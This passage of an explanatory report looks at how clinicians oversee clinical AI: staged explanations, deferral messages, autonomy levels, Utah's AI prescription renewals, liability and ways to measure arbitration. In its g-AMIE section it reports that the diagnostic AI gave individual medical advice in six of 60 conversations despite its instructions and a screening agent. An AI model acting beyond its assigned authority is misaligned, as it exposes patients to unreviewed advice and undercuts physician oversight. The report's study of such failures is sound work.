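- The model, or the equipment that supplies its data, has changed since the hospital last tested it.

The first screen should give the conclusion in one sentence, such as "This model has not learned from patients in the week after surgery", and leave the statistics for later. In *EUCA*, some participants misunderstood a graph of the training data even after the researchers had explained it. Others took a large dataset as a sign that the AI was accurate, which doesn't follow if the dataset contains nobody like the patient.

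Permanent warnings take up some of the time that staging saves. They also lose their effect if they are too common. A doctor will probably read a warning that appears on two of her 40 alerts but ignore one that appears on 20. If half of a hospital's patients fall outside the model's training population, the hospital has chosen the wrong model and can't fix the problem by changing the display.

Software can reliably check written exclusions, such as age limits or recent surgery. Unusual combinations of ordinary findings are harder to detect, so the absence of a warning means only that the software found no mismatch.

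### When the AI withholds its answer

A hospital could go further and hide the output itself whenever it is likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. Simulations of this approach usually assume that a clinician who gets no prediction decides as she would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* and found that it did not fully hold.

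They asked 259 clinicians from nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, with the same three possible causes as in their earlier heat-map experiment. Each clinician saw three cases without AI, then six with it. For 125 of them, the AI gave a score for all three diseases. For the other 134, it replaced the wrong scores and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message meant the AI might or might not have predicted the disease, and that they should judge for themselves.

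The table covers only the diseases for which the AI's score was wrong or the software would have withheld it.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's scores, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the bad scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have become worse at telling who needed treatment. If they had only become more reluctant to treat, they would have given fewer unneeded treatments than without AI, and they didn't. The researchers suggest that some clinicians took a missing score to mean that the disease was absent, or that the diseases with visible scores came to mind more easily. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment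 may do more harm than an unneeded one.

Each condition's figures have wide intervals, and Jabbour and colleagues tested them only against the results without AI, so the five-point recovery in accuracy could be due to chance. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first. But the study was unusually favorable to withholding, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real system would not have those diagnoses, so it would sometimes hide a good prediction and show a bad one.

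Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed only two percentage points more treatments with AI than without it, while the others missed 13 points more. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians. It suggests that people may be able to learn what the message means, but the study's explanation and compulsory check were not enough. It might be safer to name each disease the AI has not assessed and ask the clinician to record her own judgment of it before she closes the case, but that design is also untested.

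### Has anyone tested staged explanations?

The idea of showing AI explanations in stages owes much to two experiments outside medicine. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, built the E-meter, a program that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. One version showed only a meter for the whole text. The other also colored each word according to its effect on the rating. Both used the same simple model, which added up word scores.

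In the first experiment, 74 people predicted that the version with colored words would be more accurate before they used the program. After they had written about an emotional experience with each version, their preferences split evenly between the colored words and the plain meter. Thirteen participants called the coloring distracting, though measured workload was the same for both versions.

Of the people who preferred the meter, 24 percent did so because they believed it took the whole context of their writing into account, which neither version did. The colored words showed errors that the meter hid, such as failing to count "isolated" as negative.

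In the second experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 students. Half saw the coloring as they typed, and half saw it only after clicking a button labeled "How was this rating calculated?" Several wanted to see just the few words that mattered most. Others doubted the system because it counted "I" as slightly negative, although earlier research supports that link. After seeing the coloring, one student asked whether clicking the button again would show more. It would not, but the question gave the researchers the idea of a design with several layers.

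For a medical risk score, Springer and Whittaker propose first showing the score and a short explanation. Further clicks would show the factors that contributed most, then similar patients and their outcomes, then a tool for editing the patient's details to see how the risk changes. They did not test this design or measure whether showing information in stages improved decisions.

What a clinician sees first should not hide the AI's possible errors. Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from simplified feedback that hides possible errors at first, because it helps them form a rough idea of how the system works. That may be harmless when a program misjudges a diary entry, and they note that errors in their study had minor consequences for users. But a clinician who arbitrates is there to find the errors, and a first layer that makes the AI look more capable than it is would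 defeat that purpose.

The study closest to a direct test is also non-medical. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 32 people either a summary or a detailed description of an AI system's training data, all at once or in stages. Staging did not effectively reduce mental load, although people felt they had learned more. They preferred the detailed versions even though these took more effort. Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, shows that the AI recommended real estate and that each person saw only one of the four versions, so about eight people saw each. The page also describes the staged, detailed version's load as comparable to a summary's, which seems inconsistent with the published abstract.

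Another study shows that layering an explanation can hide what a user needs. In *Better Together?* (2024), novices used explanations with three levels of detail, the later levels meant to be fuller and more difficult. Some participants said the information most critical to them was in the third level. Several answered the study's questions by intuition, without really searching the explanations. Clinicians know far more about their patients than these participants knew about the AI, but they have less time to search.

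### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians mostly say they prefer selective detail. These preferences help predict whether people will accept a display, but they can't show whether it leads to better decisions.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about an AI tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists three main factors behind each warning. The clinicians valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, and expected to need them less as they got used to a tool. One nurse wanted less explanation for a bed assignment than for pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease.

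Rahman and colleagues also showed the clinicians the same correct warning explained by two methods. For one patient, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that had set off the hospital's own alarm, while the second method listed three other factors. The difference didn't worry the clinicians much, as long as the warning was accurate. On a ward, however, they wouldn't know in advance whether it was accurate, and a reason that doesn't fit the patient might be their only clue that it wasn't.

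Perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during cardiac surgery, have to act faster. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with eight perfusionists on a prototype that gave advice in three formats: a decision tree, a table of probabilities and a counterfactual. The perfusionists liked the decision tree best and wanted to keep control of the machine. A short chain of yes-or-no checks would suit the second layer, since a user can test each step against the patient. But experts wrote all the advice by hand, without any real AI. The perfusionists completed 84 percent of their tasks with the prototype, which suggests that it was usable but doesn't measure its effect on patients.

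Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) suggested adapting explanations to the complexity of the case and giving less experienced doctors more detail. They also wanted to know how good the explanation and the prediction were. Participants often justified a diagnosis by ruling out others, but experts gave low scores to explanations that did this.

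Written rationales misled people with less training more than they misled physicians. This evidence conflicts with the request for more detail for junior doctors, a point two of Rahman's interviewees also raised. Juniors might benefit more from seeing the source data earlier than from reading a longer argument for the AI's answer.

Opinions can also change with use, as they did with the E-meter. *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes an AI tool for hospital admissions from an emergency department. After working with it, staff were less likely to agree that a real-time dashboard could support their daily work, and they saw less use for AI in choosing the type of ward. Part of the problem was that the receiving wards lacked capacity, so a bed might not be available even when staff knew early that a patient needed one.

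### Does an unopened layer count as independent review?

In the United States, what a clinician can look up also affects whether the software legally counts as a medical device. The 2016 law exempts decision-support software only if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

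An AI that reads mammograms fails the first condition no matter how good its explanations are. The alert about the surgical patient would probably not be exempt either, because the FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, treats a clinician facing a time-critical decision as unlikely to have time for an independent review. Layering matters more for slower decisions based on records, such as which blood thinner to prescribe at a clinic appointment.

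For that kind of software, the guidance recommends a plain-language account of the intended patients, the required inputs, the method behind the recommendations, the data used to develop it and the results of validation. Makers can put this account in the software or in its labeling, which includes printed instructions, so it need not all be on the first screen. The output itself should give relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected input values. Makers can therefore probably satisfy the rule while putting most of the detail in a layer that opens on request, but a maker who disclosed a missing blood test only in the fifth layer would have a weaker case.

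A language model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its advice, but a doctor can still check the advice against the guideline it cites and the patient's kidney function.

The legal condition concerns what the software enables and what its maker intends, and it sets no minimum for how often clinicians must open the evidence. A maker who advertised eight-second decisions would struggle to argue that doctors were not meant to rely on the first screen, but one who offered a button to open the evidence could comply even if hardly anyone pressed it. Doctors would then be relying on the recommendation in practice, without the regulatory checks that the law requires for software used that way.

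## When may an AI act before a clinician has reviewed the case?

An AI may reasonably act before a clinician reviews the case if someone would notice its mistakes and could undo them before they did serious harm, and if a known person or company is responsible for any mistakes that aren't caught in time. Few clinical tasks clearly meet these conditions yet. Utah's program for AI prescription renewals is a prominent attempt, but its published results come mainly from a phase in which doctors still approved every request.

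There are good reasons to let some AI systems act before a clinician reviews the case. When an AI is much more accurate than the clinicians who check it, their corrections can lower its average accuracy, as the arithmetic for the hybrid confirmation tree showed, and the checking takes time that other patients need. But when the AI fails in a way its developers did not foresee, a clinician's review may be the only thing that stops the error.

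### Five levels of authority

The viewpoint article *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) proposes a scale from A0 to A4. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | What the AI may do | A blood pressure drug that is due for renewal |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supply information | Lists the patient's recent readings |
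| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend | Suggests renewing the drug |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that a clinician must approve for that patient | Fills in the prescription and holds it for a signature |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Carry out certain actions with no approval of the individual case | Sends the prescription if the drug is on a list and the dose is unchanged |
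| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt it | Follows the readings for months and changes the dose |

A level describes one action in one workflow, so the same product can be at A3 for renewals and A1 for dose changes. At A2, unlike at A1, the AI prepares orders that can be released with a single click, so Liu and Liu want the approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

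A3 drops that approval, which A2 still requires. Someone instead gives permission in advance for a category of cases, without having seen the patient. Under Baum and Laux's causal test, this is the step from human-in-the-loop to human-over-the-loop, because the clinician is no longer a gate but at most a switch. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places the critical transition at the same point, its Level 3.

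For a system at A3, Liu and Liu propose two documents. An "automation scope of practice" records what the AI may do and under what conditions, much as a nurse's scope of practice does. An "autonomy safety case" ties that authority to evidence from the place where the system runs, and lists the remaining risks. If a condition fails, for example if laboratory results stop arriving, the system should withhold the action or drop to a lower level. Liu and Liu add that more autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. The scale sorts systems by authority, and its worked examples provide no evidence that any system is safe at A3.

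Over half of US adults would accept AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician can review and override them, according to a Gallup survey that Vaidya (2026) reports in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*. These views don't settle whether the review must happen before the AI acts. A doctor who signs every prescription meets the condition, and arguably so does one who can cancel a prescription after the AI has sent it.

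### When does a signature count as review?

A draft law that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on November 24, 2026 tries to define when AI may act before a clinician reviews the case. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes. Assistive systems take no clinical action until a licensed clinician decides. Directive systems act before review under an approved written protocol. Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review". The last two classes could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state.

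Meaningful review means that a clinician with the power to change or reject an output evaluates it for that individual before it reaches the patient. Five practices would not count:

- spot checks on some of the outputs
- a review that comes only once the patient has received the output
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is in order, and nothing more
- a default under which the output goes out if the clinician does nothing
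- a review by someone whose workload, schedule or access to information rules out a proper judgment of the case

The last item goes further than Baum and Laux's test, which even a routine sign-off passes. Under the Utah draft, an assistive system could legally become autonomous if a hospital gave its doctors too many outputs to sign. This rule makes sense for patients, because a doctor who can't judge an output won't stop a bad one. It would be hard to enforce, since the draft as described sets no maximum number of outputs per hour.

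Even with a definition of review, a hospital still has to decide which tasks can go without it. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) suggest a criterion for AI that moves physical equipment, such as a device that repositions patients. They say the AI must be competent, but its authority should also depend on whether people could detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat its effects, and on whether the possible harm has a limit. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review article, similarly recommends human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions, and describes a nominal final check as less meaningful.

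The criterion is just as useful for software. Suppose an AI wrongly renews sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug that can raise blood potassium. The patient may feel nothing until the level is dangerous, so the error is hard to detect without a blood test. A pharmacist could interrupt it, but only if they had some reason to doubt the prescription. Stopping the drug usually lowers potassium, though it can't undo a cardiac arrest. A 30-day supply limits the exposure more than a 90-day supply, but requires more frequent renewals.

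In breast screening, applying the criterion leads to different conclusions for the AI's two possible decisions. If an AI recalled a healthy woman on its own, the assessment clinic would find the mistake within weeks, after some worry and expense. If it cleared a woman with cancer, she might not be checked again for three years. But most mammograms are normal, so hospitals would save the most time by letting the AI clear women without a human reading.

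### A physician who reviews the AI's consultations

In one design, the AI talks to the patient alone, but a physician must review its conclusions before they reach the patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this design in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* with g-AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The system takes a history by text, lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. It then summarizes the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct it. A second AI agent screens every message for individual medical advice and rewrites any that contains it, making at most three attempts per turn.

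Afterwards the system writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. On the A0–A4 scale, the diagnosis and plan are at A2. The questioning looks more like A3, because no clinician approves the individual questions.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career physician. g-AMIE and these clinicians all had to withhold advice. The overseeing physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, did not know which of the three had taken the history.

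| Who took the history | Gave no individual advice | Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI | Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 90.0% | 81.7% | 6.7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 63.3% | 16.7% |
| Early-career physicians | 71.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% |

Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians about 40 percent less time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But their edits improved diagnostic quality in four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Independent physicians rated the overseer's decision favorably in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and their usual criticism was that the overseer had not edited the note appropriately.

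The overseers may still have been useful. One common edit was to add an instruction to escalate care, which may matter more to a patient than the order of the diagnoses. The workflow was also new to them, and Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates clinicians. But the study still shows that a hospital can't assume a physician's edits make an AI's note better.

The 90 percent in the table leaves six of 60 conversations in which g-AMIE gave individual advice that no physician had reviewed, despite its instructions and the second agent. A system assigned A2 authority can therefore occasionally act beyond it.

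### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to pay $4 to have an AI service called Doctronic renew a prescription for any of about 190 medicines. State and federal laws technically don't allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signaled that it would not intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The service can't issue new prescriptions, change treatment or renew controlled drugs. It passes uncertain cases to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

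The plan removes human approval in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second stage as a check on 10 percent of cases. In both versions, the program moves from A2 to A3 at the second stage.

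Fierce Healthcare also reports results for the first five months, all from the first stage. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the other 9 percent, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician considered renewal appropriate for 97 percent of the AI's renewal recommendations.

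This procedure resembles the hybrid confirmation tree, with the second physician as tie-breaker, and it can miss the same kind of error. Nobody reviewed the 91 percent a second time, so an error made by both the AI and the first physician would count as agreement. All the physicians also worked for Doctronic. When the AI declined to renew, reviewers called 31 percent of the refusals overly cautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but some of the new approvals would probably be errors.

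According to later company data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarizes, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. This seems inconsistent with a 72 percent approval rate, unless the two figures count different stages of a request. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. As of an update about three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state has since enlisted ten volunteer clinicians to review the data.

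Critics dispute that renewals are low-risk. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, told the state that a renewal can require judging whether the patient's condition has changed, whether laboratory tests are overdue and whether a newer drug interacts with the old one. In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the program's immediate suspension. Part of the state's defense, given in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), is that ordinary renewals often get little individual attention. Comparing the program with ordinary renewals is the right test, but it requires data on how often human-approved renewals go wrong, which agreement rates between an AI and the company's physicians don't provide.

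Utah has added more companies to its AI physician experiment, and two large health systems have joined (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). Under one new arrangement, an AI issues first prescriptions for acne and a doctor reviews every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). A first prescription is medically more demanding than a renewal, but the AI has less authority here than in the later stages of the renewal program because a doctor must approve each prescription.

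### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reversed the roles by having an AI check each main decision a clinician makes. The tool, AI Consult, is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. A green signal means it found no concern. Yellow marks advice the clinician can choose to open, and red marks a possible safety problem she must look at before continuing. She still makes every decision, so the AI stays at A1.

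In 2025, Penda and OpenAI reported on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others did not. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly between the groups. The design avoids one weakness of human oversight, because software can check routine cases without fatigue. It also takes up little of the clinician's attention, since she reads a warning only when the AI flags a possible problem with something she has already done. Because the study compared AI Consult only with no AI, it can't show how much the severity levels contributed.

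### How a deferral rule works

A system at A3 needs a rule for the cases that it must hand to a human. The simplest rules are exclusions, such as Utah's ban on controlled drugs. Others depend on the individual case, and a hospital can derive them from its own records:

1. Collect past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome.
2. Group the cases by score, and count how often the AI and the clinicians were right in each group.
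3. Give each group to whichever was right more often, counting a missed disease as worse than a false alarm if it does more harm.
4. Test the rule on cases that played no part in steps 1 to 3.
5. For each new patient, look up the score and let the AI decide or defer.

With invented figures, the result could look like this:

| AI's score for disease | AI right | Clinicians right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
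| Below 0.1 | 99% | 97% | AI |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 85% | 92% | Clinician |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 60% | 58% | Neither is good: order another test |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 80% | 88% | Clinician |
| Above 0.9 | 97% | 95% | AI |

The middle row shows why low confidence alone is a poor reason to defer. Handing over a case helps only if the human is likely to do better.

CoDoC, which Google researchers and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learned a rule of this kind from AI scores, past clinical decisions and outcomes, without using the images. On records from British breast screening, it produced 25 percent fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66 percent. In tuberculosis triage, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 percent for three of the five commercial AI systems tested. *The case for delegated AI autonomy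 for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) argues for the same division of labor, in which the AI acts alone on cases that meet set criteria and supports a clinician on the rest.

CoDoC's results came from stored decisions that readers had made while working through ordinary lists. Under a deferral rule, readers would see mainly difficult cases and know that the AI had deferred them. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw that an AI had deferred missed more needed treatments than when they worked without AI. The London arbitration study showed how far a projected gain can shrink once people make the decisions.

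### Ten thousand renewals

Suppose an AI handles 10,000 renewals, 100 of them wrongly, and that reviewers recognize 80 percent of the errors they see.

| Cases reviewed before sending | Number | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A random 5% | 500 | 5 | 4 | 96 |
| The 5% with the lowest confidence | 500 | 40 | 32 | 68 |
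| All | 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Choosing cases by confidence catches eight times as many errors as choosing at random, for the same work. Reviewing every case would catch the most errors if reviewers stayed equally alert, but that is unlikely. In ten hours, they would have 3.6 seconds for each of 10,000 renewals or 72 seconds for each of 500.

The 80 percent is uncertain too. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians spotted only 15.8 percent of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. If hurried reviewers performed that badly, checking all 10,000 renewals would catch about 16 errors, half as many as a careful review of the right 500 would catch.

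The method fails when the AI is confidently wrong. In the example, 60 errors are among the 9,500 renewals that nobody opens. Now suppose the pharmacy record stops including drugs prescribed in hospital. The AI wrongly renews another 50 prescriptions that clash with those drugs, all with high confidence because it detects no clash. There are now 150 errors, but the reviewers of low-confidence cases still catch 32 and notice no change. A random 5 percent of renewals would contain two or three of the new errors. That is too few to protect patients, but it gives reviewers some chance of discovering the fault, so a random sample belongs in monitoring after launch.

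Jaiswal and colleagues raised this problem about Utah's system in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Public documents did not show that the system had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. As Nonalgorithmic quotes them, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Treating missing data as a reason to defer would partly solve the problem, but only for gaps that someone had anticipated. For example, a rule could send every sacubitril-valsartan renewal without a recent potassium result to a clinician, however confident the AI is.

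### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. They should remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the AI (automation bias). Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

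None of this requires a clinician to approve each case. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a hospital could in principle comply at A3 by having a supervisor who can step in. Utah's draft defines review more strictly, but it also offers a legal route for systems that operate without review.

Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of the European duties. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice misled even physicians trained to evaluate AI output. The power to override an AI also does little if clinicians don't have time to work out when they should use it.

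An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices.

Human oversight can even deprive patients of a right. EU data protection law gives people safeguards against decisions based solely on automated processing, including information about the logic involved. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that these safeguards may not apply when a clinician formally makes the decision. A doctor who signs off without reviewing the case could thus weaken the patient's claim to an explanation while adding no protection. The AI Act gives patients a separate claim to an explanation when a high-risk system shapes a decision, but neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation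 contains.

### Overruling the AI, and following it, in front of a jury

A radiologist who overrules a correct AI may look worse in court than one who made the same mistake without AI. In an experiment that Nonalgorithmic summarizes, Bernstein and colleagues gave 652 adults a malpractice case about a missed brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3 percent sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9 percent sided with the patient. That share dropped to 48.8 percent when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

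In a second experiment, about 75 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. In trials so far, answering before seeing the AI's advice has not made clinicians more accurate, but a record of that first answer may protect them in court. Clinicians and hospitals could therefore disagree about whether clinicians using the same system should answer before seeing its advice.

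Jurors also see an unrepresentative set of cases. The London arbiters were nearly always right when they overruled the AI's advice to recall a woman, but only their few mistakes could lead to a lawsuit over a missed cancer. Radiologists who fear that lawsuit might start to uphold every flag, and more healthy women would then be recalled. Judging by the mock verdicts, telling juries how often the AI raises false alarms is a simple corrective.

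Utah's draft would be fairly protective of a clinician who follows the AI. If the output is wrong, the law would presume that she met the standard of care unless something the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could rebut this by showing that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error. Together with jurors' dislike of ignored warnings, the presumption could push clinicians to accept advice they doubt. It would also make the display legally important, because a clinician could reasonably have noticed a warning on the screen.

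### Is it fair to hold the physician responsible?

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license doctors, stated that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. Ashoo, an emergency physician, sees why that made sense, since doctors already answer for decisions based on tests, guidelines and software. But he questions whether they can still check what the AI tells them.

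In his account, a physician checks a written answer in three steps. She confirms that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, then that the AI interpreted them correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows and suits this patient. The first step is easy, but the third can mean redoing the work the AI was supposed to save. A doctor with a minute per case then takes the blame for errors she had no practical way to find, while the company that built the system and the hospital that set her workload may escape it.

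One reply is that patients need somebody to answer for their care. Jaiswal and colleagues note that when a physician wrongly renews a drug, there is a named clinician with a license, a board and an insurer. With Doctronic, responsibility is spread among the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, although the company carries malpractice insurance and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. This is a good argument for making one party clearly liable, though that party doesn't have to be the physician.

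Another reply moves the liability to whoever controls the risk. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance, according to Penultimate's newsletter *who is responsible when the software acts*. The association's framework of October 2026 adds that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA*. Likewise, under Utah's draft, anyone who controls a system that acts before review, including its developer, could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them.

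A third possibility is to leave the physician responsible but give her the means to carry out that responsibility. Utah's definition of meaningful review does part of this, and the draft would also bar hospitals from requiring doctors to use an AI tool as a condition of employment. That protection may be weak in practice, since a doctor who declines the tool still has the same number of patients to see.

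Responsibility seems fairest when it falls on whoever controls the decision. At A2, a physician who has time and the relevant records can fairly answer for what she approves. If the hospital allows her only 3.6 seconds per renewal, its choice of that limit matters more than her approval. Utah's draft does not rule out holding the hospital responsible, because the presumption that protects clinicians does not cover a hospital's choices in selecting, configuring, deploying or monitoring a system. At A3 she approves nothing in advance, and holding her responsible for a case she never saw would protect neither her nor the patient.

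## How can a hospital tell whether its clinicians' arbitration works?

A hospital can tell whether arbitration works only if it records what its clinicians thought before they saw the AI's output, what they finally decided and what turned out to be true. The override rate is not enough, because the same rate can come from clinicians who slightly improve on the AI and from clinicians who do much worse than it. Overrides are much easier to count, though, and reviews such as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* include override rates among the things to monitor.

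### Two wards with the same override rate

Suppose two wards each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases. In both, the AI alone would be right in 90.0 percent of cases and the clinicians alone in 86.0 percent.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and AI agree and are right | 780 | 780 |
| Clinician and AI agree and are wrong | 20 | 20 |
| They disagree and the AI is right | 120, of which clinicians override 60 | 120, of which clinicians override 100 |
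| They disagree and the AI is wrong | 80, of which clinicians override 64 | 80, of which clinicians override 24 |
| Total overrides | 124 | 124 |
| Final accuracy | 90.4% | 82.4% |

A clinician adds a correct decision by overriding a wrong output and removes one by overriding a right output. Ward A gains 64 correct decisions and loses 60, which puts it 0.4 points above the AI alone. Ward B gains 24 and loses 100, which puts it 7.6 points below.

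With an override rate of 12.4 percent, final accuracy can be anywhere from 78.4 to 93.6 percent, depending on which outputs the clinicians override. Ward B would have had a higher final accuracy, about 87.5 percent, if its clinicians had chosen their 124 overrides at random from the 200 disagreements. When the AI contradicts them, they accept 17 percent of its right advice and 70 percent of its wrong advice. This could happen if the AI gave more persuasive reasons for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

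Even Ward A does not clearly outperform the AI. Its lead is four cases in 1,000 (0.4 percentage points), with a 95 percent interval from −1.8 to 2.6 points.

A high rate of agreement is also hard to interpret because it may reflect either appropriate reliance or overreliance, as Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*. Many studies don't report the rate at all. None of the 11 studies in the review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

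The override rate is still useful as an early warning. If it doubles within a week, something about the model, the patients or the staff has probably changed, and the hospital should find out what.

### Testing before launch

Regulatory clearance doesn't show how a hospital's own clinicians will use an AI. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital therefore needs its own test, which could have two stages.

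In the first stage, the AI runs on current patients but clinicians can't see its output. Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, did this with a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model ran on 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024 and that the hospital stored its predictions. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend using this stage to check the AI's accuracy on local patients, including subgroups, and to estimate how many alerts staff would get.

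The hospital should also pair each hidden output with the decision the clinician made at the time. Once the outcomes are known, it will have its own equivalents of the first four counts in the two-ward example (780, 20, 120 and 80), before anyone has seen the AI's advice. In that example, the clinician and the AI are both wrong in 20 of the 1,000 cases, so even perfect arbitration could not exceed 98 percent accuracy. This stage takes a long time for a disease as rare as breast cancer is in screening.

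The second stage is a simulation in which clinicians judge stored cases, because running the AI silently can't show how they will react to its output. The simulation needs three arms (no AI, the AI's answer alone, and the answer with an explanation) to separate the effect of the answer from that of the explanation.

Clinicians should record a first judgment before seeing any AI output, but this changes what the hospital is testing, because people seldom abandon an answer they have committed to. If the hospital plans to show the output immediately on the ward, it should collect the first judgments in a separate session some weeks earlier, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists.

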